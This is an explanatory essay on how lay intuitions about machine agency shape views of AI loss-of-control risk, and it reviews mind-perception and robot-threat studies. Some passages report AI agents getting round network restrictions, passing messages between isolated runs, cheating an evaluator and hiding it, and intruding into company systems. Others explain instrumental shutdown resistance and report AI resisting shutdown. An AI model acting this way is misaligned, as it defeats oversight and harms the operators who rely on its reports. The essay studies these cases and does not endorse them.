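# How lay intuitions about machine agency shape judgments of AI loss-of-control risk

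## Agency, minds and loss of control: the terms and the question

In debates about artificial intelligence, loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Governments and researchers count it among the main risks of advanced AI, though experts disagree widely about how likely it is. People worry about losing control of a guard dog or a mercenary army, but not of a hammer, even though a hammer can hurt someone when its owner swings it at them or its head flies off. Whether loss of control of AI seems a sensible fear therefore depends partly on which of these people think AI resembles, and they can decide that by intuition without knowing how the systems work.

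Psychologists have studied such intuitions for about two decades. Their vocabulary overlaps with that of AI safety research, which causes confusion, mostly over the word "agency".

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an official definition of loss of control. The report reviews the evidence, and more than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The last condition is strict. If a chatbot threatens its users for a week and the company then withdraws it, the chatbot has misbehaved, but the company has not lost control of it in this sense.

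Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person wants the harm and uses the AI system to cause it, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty someone's bank account. It also differs from ordinary malfunction, which Bengio and colleagues discuss under reliability. There, systems fail at what people ask of them, for instance by inventing facts or writing faulty code. The damage can be serious, but the operator can still turn the system off. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction too, but they set it apart because the system would have to use considerable abilities against the people overseeing it.

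Loss of control can overlap with misuse. Someone could instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe AI ought to be free of it, and the result would still be loss of control if nobody could regain control of the system. Loss of control can also happen without a machine rebelling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio and colleagues call this kind "passive" and leave it out of their chapter on loss of control. It matters here because a person looking for a rebellious machine could easily miss it.

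Two other official definitions are broader, and neither requires the loss of control to be permanent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses similar wording.

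The difference matters in practice because the Panel was writing about a real event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities in real-world environments, but at least part of that judgment was out of date by the summer. Because people stopped the agents, the episode does not meet the February definition, though it comes much closer to meeting the Panel's.

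### Why the argument turns on agency

Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Agency is relevant to the propensity. The usual worry is that a system is "misaligned", meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

In this context, a "goal" can be simply an outcome that a system has learned to steer towards, without any assumption that the system desires it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, although the researchers intended it to learn to collect the coin.

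The argument about shutdown starts with a system that picks its actions by how far they advance some goal. Suppose the goal is unfinished and the system has information that someone is about to switch it off. An action that prevents the shutdown then ranks above one that allows it, even if the system has no fear of death, because the system can't advance the goal once it is off.

AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. For example, a system that books freight and one that searches for new antibiotics both get less done when switched off, so staying on helps each achieve its goal.

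The argument depends on conditions that people can reasonably dispute. It requires a system that pursues a goal over time and has the information and means to interfere. A system whose task ends with the present answer has little to gain by interfering, and one that gives enough weight to obeying a stop command would rank obeying above resisting. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the UN Panel's Preliminary Report found AI systems that had resisted human attempts to shut them down. That finding alone does not establish whether instrumental reasoning of this kind caused the resistance.

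The argument also doesn't require an AI to have feelings. Bengio and colleagues define every capability on their list by a system's observable behavior, and they add that the definitions involve no assumptions about consciousness. The agentic capabilities on the list are acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks, using tools and reaching goals despite obstacles.

### What psychologists mean by agency

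In psychology, "agency" refers to something that people perceive, whether or not it is there. The standard source, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), examined what people mean when they credit something with a mind. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters in 78 pairs on a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a baby, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, which covered 18 capacities and six questions about personal judgments.

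Gray and colleagues then averaged the ratings and ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying scales that could account for many overlapping ratings. They found two. The larger, which they named Experience, accounted for 88% of the variation and covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The other, Agency, accounted for 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in Agency and low in Experience. They rated the robot moderate in Agency and low in Experience, according to a later paper, *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*.

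Gray and colleagues found that the two scales correlated with different moral judgments. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that two ratings rise together almost in step. The more Agency a character had, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (r = 0.82). The correlation between Experience and deserved punishment was only 0.22. Reluctance to harm a character was more strongly correlated with Experience (r = 0.85) than with Agency (r = 0.26).

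Thirteen characters is a small base for a theory of how people see minds, and only one of them was a machine. The respondents were volunteers who came mostly through psychology websites, and 78% were white and 70% Christian. The description of the robot, Kismet, reproduced in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), emphasized how it responds to people with its gaze, face and babble, and used the word "his". People might well have rated a warehouse robot differently. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) also called the conclusion that there are two scales premature, because the scales may capture how people understand differences between beings, which is narrower than how they think about mental life. Later research on machines has still largely kept the two scales and their terms.

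A larger problem in connecting this work to AI risk is that the capacities most closely tied to the Agency scale were self-control and morality. The survey described morality as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. Planning was less closely tied to the scale. A machine high in Agency would therefore have a conscience and restrain itself, whereas a machine with the kind of agency that worries Bengio and colleagues would carry out long plans with or without scruples. Seeing agency in a machine might then make some people trust it and others fear it.

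### Autonomy, sentience and anthropomorphism

Agency is different from autonomy, which means acting on one's own goals without outside direction. A driverless taxi plans a route and acts on it, which is enough for a passenger to see some agency in it, but the passenger chooses the destination. A taxi that decided for itself where to go would have autonomy. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any machine that runs without an operator, which is why people call the taxi an "autonomous vehicle".

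Sentience is the capacity to have feelings such as pleasure and pain, and it belongs with Experience. One can imagine sentience without autonomy, as in a machine that suffers but has no say in anything, or autonomy without sentience, as in a machine that runs a company but feels nothing. People do not separate the two so clearly. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an AI to participants as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Participants who read that the AI was sentient also saw it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of described autonomy on perceived sentience.

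Anthropomorphism, the broadest of the three, means attributing any human trait, motive or feeling to something that is not human. Someone who thinks a robot vacuum cleaner looks sad is anthropomorphising it, even if they don't think it has a plan. People may also see some agency in a machine without feeling that they are comparing it to a human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* points out that people build machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, so their idea of a machine includes these abilities but not feelings.

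### The design stance and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances people take when predicting what a thing will do, and *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) sets them out for robotics. From the physical stance, people predict from cause and effect, as when a ball rolls towards the edge of a table. From the design stance, they rely on what the makers built the thing to do, as when they expect a machine to stamp a part because someone pressed a button. When people treat a machine as an agent, they take the intentional stance: they treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act on them.

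People routinely take the intentional stance towards one another, but they may take it towards a machine merely because it is convenient. Someone who says a chess program "wants" to protect its queen can use that description to predict the next move without believing it. Whether such descriptions are accurate for today's AI is a separate question. Schellen and Wykowska describe a questionnaire intended to measure which stance people adopt. It shows photographs of a humanoid robot receiving three coins and looking at them, and asks respondents to choose whether the robot is counting or thinks it deserves more.

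The OpenAI incident posed much the same choice on a larger scale. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objected that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026) dismissed talk of "rogue" agents as unhelpful anthropomorphism. The Panel had partly agreed. It called neglected cybersecurity the default interpretation and the immediate lesson, but said the graver concern was training that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

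Both sides can accept the same record of events but expect different things to happen next. If the problem was a badly built enclosure and a careless company, a better enclosure and legal liability should fix most of it. If the agents were pursuing a goal, one should expect them to look for a gap in the next enclosure too.

### From a cue to a policy

A lay judgment about loss of control can be described as a chain of steps. It starts with a cue, such as a humanlike voice, a movement that looks purposeful or a headline about a rogue agent. The cue leads a person to perceive agency in the machine. The perceived agency makes the machine seem threatening, and this sense of threat leads the person to support a policy, such as a law that slows AI development.

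Any of these links could fail. A person may notice the voice and see no agency behind it, or see agency and find it reassuring. This research also uses "threat" broadly. Pauketat and colleagues list studies in which people felt threatened by AI that invades privacy, replaces humans, acts unethically or becomes conscious. A respondent who fears losing their job to AI can therefore score high on perceived threat without having thought about loss of control.

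Technical expertise could affect every link, and not always in the same direction. An engineer may discount a humanlike voice because they know how easily a company can add one. They may accept that a system pursues goals and trust the safeguards around it, or fear the system and trust regulators even less. Someone who has followed the argument about shutdown has a reason for concern that does not depend on voices or faces. Training might also only teach people to stop saying that a machine "wants" things, without changing the intuition.

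Correlations are only weak evidence that one factor causes another. If people who see more agency in AI also fear it more, the perception may cause the fear, the fear may cause the perception, or exposure to science fiction may cause both. An experiment can help separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read about either an autonomous AI or an ordinary one. If the first group ends up more worried, the description is the likely cause. However, the setting is somewhat artificial, and a reaction to a paragraph in a survey may fade within hours.

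Researchers often report the size of such a difference as d, the gap between the two group averages measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average):

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If one group rates the threat of AI at 4.3 on average on a seven-point scale and another rates it at 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the more worried group would score above a random member of the other about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. At d = 0.8, which is conventionally large, the figure is about 71.

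Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain, so a cue can barely move public opinion on a policy even when every link is real. For example, a cue might raise perceived agency by 0.5 standard deviations, while each standard deviation of perceived agency adds 0.3 to perceived threat and each standard deviation of threat adds 0.3 to support for a policy. If the cue has no other route to opinion, it moves support by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045 standard deviations, which is probably too small to detect in a survey of ordinary size.

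## What makes people see a machine as an agent

People can see agency in moving shapes that have no faces or voices. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The 34 women in the first experiment were asked only to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men and a woman.

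### Movement that seems to have a purpose

The shapes had no human features, so viewers must have been responding to how they moved. The shapes seemed to start moving by themselves. On the screen, a triangle and a flap (the "door") moved together, but all 33 of these women wrote that the shapes moved the door, not the reverse. The movement also seemed aimed at something. When the large triangle followed the disc around inside the rectangle without touching it, viewers saw a chase.

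In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 other students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "dominating". Because the instructions told them to see people, this result cannot show that they would have done so unprompted, but it does show that viewers largely agree on the motives once they look for them. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse and answered similar questions. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. The reversed film had the same shapes and the same amount of movement, so those seem to be enough for people to see agents, while they use the order of events to infer what the agents want.

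An AI agent that works through a computer has no visible body, but a log of its actions can look much like the film. If the agent tries a command, the system blocks it, and the agent then tries another route to the same file, a reader will probably see persistence, whatever produced the commands.

### The three-factor theory

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise. Researchers who study robots still use the theory.

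"Elicited agent knowledge" is what people know about being human. They know this better than anything else, so it comes to mind first when they reason about something unfamiliar. They are more likely to apply it to a machine that reminds them of a person.

Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. A driver doesn't need a theory about a car that starts every morning, but when it won't start, thinking of it as stubborn gives the driver at least some way to reason about it.

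"Sociality motivation" is the need for company. In one study described in Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to things such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

The theory implies that people anthropomorphize only some of the time. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, credits David Hume with identifying the main triggers but argues that he was wrong to think people anthropomorphize everything. The theory also attributes much of anthropomorphism to the observer. Effectance and sociality describe the person, so someone could come to see more agency in a chatbot because they have become lonelier or more confused, even if the chatbot has not changed.

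### Unpredictable machines

In 2010 Waytz, Epley and colleagues published the fullest test of effectance. They first asked people about their own computers, and those who reported more malfunctions were also more inclined to think the computer had a mind. This is only a correlation, and people who think their computer has moods may also remember more of its failures.

Three experiments compared gadgets and robots that worked predictably with ones that did not. In all three, participants credited the unpredictable machines with more mental states. Brain scans also showed more activity in regions people use to think about other people's minds. In another experiment, everyone watched videos of a robot, but the researchers paid some participants, chosen at random, to predict what it would do. Those with money at stake anthropomorphised the robot more. This is perhaps the neatest result, because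 everyone saw the same robot and differed only in how much they needed to understand it.

Waytz also describes an older experiment in which people watched marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who did not control it were significantly more likely to. In another set of studies, people played games for money against an unknown opponent. They were more likely to think the opponent had intentions, rather than being a mindless computer, when they lost money or got an unfair share.

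In these experiments, the lack of control or the bad outcome came before the perception of agency, which complicates the idea that people first perceive agency and then feel threatened. News that an AI system has escaped its restrictions could therefore make people see it as more of an agent, whatever the story shows about its goals.

Today's AI systems are well suited to produce this effect. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics* lists unknown or unobservable causal mechanisms among the sources of uncertainty that make people anthropomorphise robots. Developers train a language model instead of writing out its rules, and what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a program. The same question can also get different answers on different days. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people fall back on intentional explanations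 of machines when they are uncertain and have no better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers. A mechanic can explain that a "stubborn" car has a flat battery, but even an expert often has no comparable explanation for a language model's behaviour.

People may also remember surprising encounters with AI more readily. *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys in which participants could choose which kind of encounter with an AI to describe. In the first survey, 63 of 159 participants chose a time when the AI did something unexpected or surprising, while 20 chose a time when it seemed to plan or make sophisticated decisions. Surprises may just be easier to write about, though.

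Unpredictability is a poor guide to whether a machine has goals. A slot machine is unpredictable but has no goals. A strong chess program does have a goal, winning, and it wins so reliably that people can predict the result even when they can't predict its moves.

### Human likeness and language

Small human touches can be enough to make people see a machine as an agent. In a driving simulator study that Chicago Booth describes, Waytz, Epley and a colleague gave a self-driving car a name, Iris, and a woman's voice, and riders then treated it as having something of a mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds to these cues a human shape, gestures and the sense that a robot belongs to one's own group. Under the three-factor theory, all of these cues bring knowledge about humans to mind.

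Language is probably the most important of these cues now, because so many people meet AI as text on a screen. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both Agency and Experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. Frequent use may lead people to sense a mind in ChatGPT, or people who sense a mind in it may enjoy using it more.

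Talking with a machine does not always make people see it as more of an agent, though. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at places such as fairs and a museum and had them chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion made with the app Replika. On a seven-point scale, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for Agency before the chat and Jackie at 3.92 afterwards. Experience ratings hardly differed (2.31 and 2.29). The comparison is rough because the two ratings concern different things, and some participants had read beforehand that Jackie had no mind. Still, it gives no sign that a short, friendly chat leads people to attribute more agency to a machine. In the chat logs, some participants asked Jackie whether it had a mind.

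### Signs of self-preservation

Living things try to stay alive, so a machine that seems to want to keep running may look like something with a will. Vuong, La and colleagues (2023), in *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, examined this link in answers that 266 US residents gave in 2018. Each respondent had described an encounter with an AI and then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it "seeks continued functioning" and that it "has a mind of its own". The two beliefs went together. The fitted equation was:

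belief in a mind = 1.12 + 0.58 × C − 0.06 × F × C

C is the belief that the AI seeks to continue functioning, and F is familiarity with AI, scored from 1 (extremely familiar) to 5 (not familiar at all). For someone extremely familiar with AI, moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement on C raises the predicted belief that the AI has a mind by about 2.1 points, compared with about 1.1 points for someone with no familiarity.

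Vuong and colleagues conclude that familiarity strengthens the link, but their equation can't establish this because it has no separate term for familiarity. If people who know AI well credit it with more mind in all cases, that difference can appear in the equation only as a steeper slope for those people. The direction of cause is also unclear, because someone who already believes that an AI has a mind may infer that it wants to keep that mind.

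AI safety researchers argue that an AI with an unfinished task may resist shutdown even if it has no will to live, because it can't finish the task once it is shut down. A lay person who hears that an AI resisted shutdown may take this as a sign that it is alive, and so share the researchers' worry for a different reason.

### How researchers measure attribution

The simplest way to measure how much agency people see in a machine is to ask them. Ladak and colleagues adapted two questions from Gray and colleagues, asking participants to rate from 0 to 100 how far an entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. The average of the two ratings is the entity's Agency score. This method is quick and makes it easy to compare different entities, such as a chatbot and a cat, but it assumes that people had an opinion about a chatbot's self-control before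 they were asked.

In the InStance test, which includes the item with the robot and the three coins, people judge explanations of behaviour instead. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) photographed a child-sized humanoid robot called iCub in 34 everyday scenarios, with three pictures for each. Below the pictures were two sentences, one explaining the behaviour mechanically (such as by calibration or a malfunction) and the other mentally (such as by curiosity or a desire). Participants moved a slider towards the sentence they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

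The 106 Italian speakers who took the test averaged 40.73, so they leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this average is significantly above zero, but that shows little because no answer can fall below zero. The differences between scenarios are more informative, since the averages ranged from about 10 to about 78 even though the robot was the same throughout.

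Participants also differed in ways the overall average doesn't show. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 favored mechanical explanations overall and 27 (30%) favored mental ones. Their individual answers tended to be near the ends of the slider, so they mostly chose one kind of explanation for each scenario. People who knew robots scored slightly lower, but there were only 17 of them, too few to show how technical training affects the scores.

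Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the scenarios to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best. These fell into two groups. Scenarios showing iCub with a person had an average score of 50.78, and those showing it alone averaged 30.62. The actions also differed between the groups, so company may not explain the whole 20-point gap, but the setting clearly matters a good deal.

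Scores on the test correlated at about 0.4 with ratings of the robot's agency on an ordinary scale, so the two methods overlap but aren't interchangeable. Spatola and colleagues had expected people who enjoy mental effort to choose mental explanations less often. Those people chose them slightly more often, which is weak evidence against the idea that people default to mental explanations to save effort.

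The test has weaknesses. Before running it, Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the supposedly mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the team rewrote 15 pairs. The test also lacks a good human comparison, because when the team tried a version with a person in place of the robot, participants found it very strange to explain someone's behaviour by the calibration of motors.

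### Where people place AI

The broadest comparison comes from Ladak and colleagues, who surveyed 975 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. The survey covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant rated a random 13 of the 26 after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The table gives some of the average Agency scores.

| Entity | Agency (0–100) |
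|---|---|
| Rock | 4.01 |
| Jennie, a robot puppy (lowest AI) | 21.85 |
| Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy (highest AI) | 39.42 |
| Adult human | 93.72 |

Participants rated every AI system above the inanimate objects and below an ant, but they rated ants surprisingly high, above chickens. Five of the AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from a chicken's. The descriptions may have contributed to ants' high rating, since participants read that ants work together to build nests and defend their colony, and that chickens can lay eggs.

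A lifelike appearance did little to raise Agency scores. Jennie, which has realistic movements and expressions, scored lowest of the AI systems on Agency and highest on Experience. Cicero and AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, have no bodies and scored highest on Agency. People seem to attribute feelings more than planning to a machine with a lifelike body, and planning to one that beats people at strategy games. Appearance may still matter, since the humanoid robot Sophia scored fairly well on both. AgentGPT, described to participants in two sentences as able to carry out tasks autonomously and break instructions into subtasks, was the closest of the 14 systems to today's AI agents. It scored somewhat higher than ChatGPT, though many participants may have known nothing else about it.

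Ladak and colleagues also asked separately about moral responsibility, which helps because the original Agency scale combines planning with conscience. People can apparently think that a machine plans well without thinking that it is morally responsible for what it does. Among the AI systems, Cicero scored highest for Agency but relatively low on moral agency (whether it would be wrong for it to harm someone, and whether it would deserve to be held responsible). A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest on moral agency, with 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee.

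The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked more directly about goals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves with a total of 3,500 US adults, weighted to match the population. The first wave ran in late 2021, and the second put the same questions to new respondents in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The third, a supplement that summer, asked about language models and policy. Between the first two waves, AI went from a specialist subject to a household one, but its average rating for thinking analytically rose only from 62.7 to 67.1 out of 100, and its rating for having feelings only from 33.7 to 36.5.

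In the supplement, respondents rated language models on several abilities that matter for loss of control, again from 0 to 100:

| Ability | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Maintaining human-safe goals | 45.7 |
| Controlling themselves | 45.0 |
| Seeking power | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| Deciding their own goals | 41.6 |

These numbers probably reflect disagreement and uncertainty about whether language models have goals of their own, rather than a shared view that they do to a moderate degree. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, so many people must have answered far from the average in both directions. Others may have left the slider near the middle because they had no idea. In the supplement's companion wave, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% said that none was, and 39.0% were not sure.

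The AIMS averages are also higher than any AI system's Agency score in the 26-entity study. This may be entirely because the questions differ. People may also rate a chatbot lower when they have just rated a chimpanzee and an adult human, whereas AIMS respondents had no such comparisons alongside the question. Either way, a score of 42 out of 100 means little unless we know what else people rated.

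Both sets of ratings predate the AI agents that got round OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026. More recent evidence is less direct. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a faked kidnapping or a loss of data. The jurors could divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI. People can blame faulty brakes for a crash without seeing the brakes as an agent, but the jurors who faulted the AI did so even though they had just been trained in what legal fault means and could have assigned all of it to the other three parties.

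### Do people mean it?

People say that the printer hates them, and nobody takes this literally. Much of this research may likewise have measured how people talk about machines, not what they believe about them. Marchesi and colleagues accept that this may be so for robots. Anthis and colleagues describe a similar view, dating from experiments in the 1990s, that people apply manners and stereotypes to computers out of habit, even if they don't consciously believe that the computer is like a person.

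Mental language is also convenient. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. In another of the 2010 experiments, Waytz and colleagues gave people a set of things that included a puppy, a robot and the runaway alarm clock, and told them to write about some in human terms and others objectively. People felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms. They probably did not believe that the alarm clock had an inner life, since they were following instructions, but the language still gave them a sense of mastery. It is unknown whether it made their predictions more accurate.

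The rating scales are harder to dismiss as loose talk, because anyone who thinks a machine has no agency can answer "not at all". People did use the bottom of the scale when they rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, which suggests that they were not attributing mental capacities figuratively. Agency ratings are more ambiguous, because a respondent who says that AlphaZero makes plans might mean only that it searches through moves. "Deciding their own goals" is harder to interpret that way, and language models still averaged 41.6 on it.

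Epley has said of the brain scans that perceiving a mind in a machine "may not be mere metaphor". The scans suggest that people use the same mental processes to think about gadgets as they do to think about other people. But they presumably use those processes for characters in novels too, so the scans cannot show whether anyone believes a gadget has a mind.

Whether people see a machine as an agent may depend on when they make the judgment. In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Banks and Li suggest that people may see a mind in a machine while they are dealing with it and deny it afterwards. Surveys mostly record the later, more considered judgment, while someone watching a robot ignore an order would be making the earlier one.

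People may fear losing control of an AI without sincerely believing that it has a mind. Someone who predicts its behaviour by asking what it "wants" will expect it to work around a restriction, and can worry about that while insisting that it wants nothing. They may be less sure of that prediction than of one about a human, though. In an earlier experiment that Marchesi and colleagues discuss, people explained the actions of a robot and a human in much the same mental terms, but they were less confident about the robot.

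## Does perceived autonomy make AI seem more threatening?

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots carrying out various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group then rated robots in general as significantly more threatening, had more negative attitudes towards them, and was more opposed to robotics research.

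The researchers measured two kinds of threat, a distinction that comes from research on hostility between human groups. "Realistic" threats are to people's safety, jobs and resources, while "identity" threats are to the sense that humans are unique and distinct from machines. The autonomous robots raised both. Loss of control would count as a realistic threat, but so would a robot that obeys every instruction and takes someone's job on a production line.

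### Autonomy and disobedience

People who viewed the autonomous robots learned both that the robots acted on their own and that they could ignore orders. The second fact could cause worry by itself, just as someone who hears that a dog ignores its owner's commands will sensibly keep away from it without any theory about the dog's mind. The possibility of disobedience makes this experiment relevant to loss of control, but autonomy alone might have worried people less.

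In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) tested a milder kind of autonomy. They gave 163 German students a picture and a description of VIVA, a home robot about as tall as a primary school child. In one version, VIVA moves around the flat on command and plays music when its owner asks. In the other, it moves around on its own, decides when to drive to its charging station and suggests music without being asked, though the owner still decides whether to listen.

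Students who read about the more autonomous VIVA did not list more negative thoughts about living with it (3.45 on average, against 3.64). They also liked it more, rating it 5.18 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.76 for the less autonomous version (d ≈ 0.47). They reported somewhat more mixed feelings, but the difference was no longer significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for each student's comfort with technology.

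This is weak evidence that autonomy doesn't harm a robot's image, because the students rated the autonomous VIVA only slightly more autonomous than the other (4.55 against 4.18). The difference in liking was larger, so something else in the text may have caused it. The autonomous VIVA greets its owner and asks what they would like, and students also found its behaviour more socially acceptable, so they may have liked it more because it was polite.

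The students' lists of worries also suggest that people can have many objections to a robot at home without worrying much that it will escape their control. Stapels and Eyssel sorted 143 entries under privacy and data security and 81 under people losing their own autonomy, for instance by coming to depend on the robot. Only 22 fell under realistic threat, a category that included the entry "Danger of becoming autonomous".

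### Feeling in control and feeling unique

Złotowski and colleagues also examined why the autonomous robots put people off, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for some of the increase in negative attitudes and in opposition to research, and realistic threat was often the stronger. However, the experiment varied what people heard about the robots, not how threatened they felt. People who disliked the robots in the video might have rated them as threatening for that reason, and the analysis could look much the same.

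In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) had 125 people meet a virtual reality character in a laboratory. Participants believed the character was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. The study helps explain why some people felt more threatened than others, but it can't establish that the character's autonomy caused the threat, because everyone met the same supposedly autonomous character.

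Control here means control over a laboratory meeting, which a participant could presumably end by leaving. This is very different from control over AI systems that nobody can switch off. Still, the result suggests that perceived agency and perceived threat could rise together even if neither caused the other. In the earlier experiments with gadgets and marbles, people were more likely to see intentions in things they could not predict or control, and a lack of control might also make people feel threatened.

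Worries about human uniqueness don't require autonomy. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 people in the United States a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with either an android built to look like its engineer or a small robot that was obviously not a person. Depending on the version, the robot and the narrator claimed either that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis, weightlifting and chess, or only that they could do these tasks.

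When people were told that the robots could outperform humans, those who saw the android found robots in general more threatening than those who saw the small robot did. Without that claim, the difference was not significant. So a machine can seem threatening because it looks human and outperforms humans, even if nobody has suggested that it has goals of its own. This matters for news about AI because systems reported as more autonomous are usually also reported as more capable.

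Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *I, Robot*, measured perceived agency itself. In two studies, students rated pictures of robots for Agency, Experience and the damage the robots might do to humans and human identity. The table gives the correlations between Agency and perceived damage.

| Type of robot | 60 students | 67 students, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Humanoid | 0.31 | 0.26 |
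| Android (nearly human in appearance) | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Müller and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent because the correlation for androids was not significant in one study and the correlation for mechanical robots was not significant in the other. But with so few students, each figure could easily be off by 0.2 or more, and all six are compatible with a single modest correlation of about 0.26. Experience correlated with perceived damage about as strongly as Agency did, so these results give no reason to think that agency is especially threatening. The damage scale is also only loosely related to loss of control, since one of its statements was about whether the robot could damage relations between people.

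### The Corion experiments

People who read that a machine has feelings tend to assume that it is also autonomous, so an experiment on either trait can unintentionally test both. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two in four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four.

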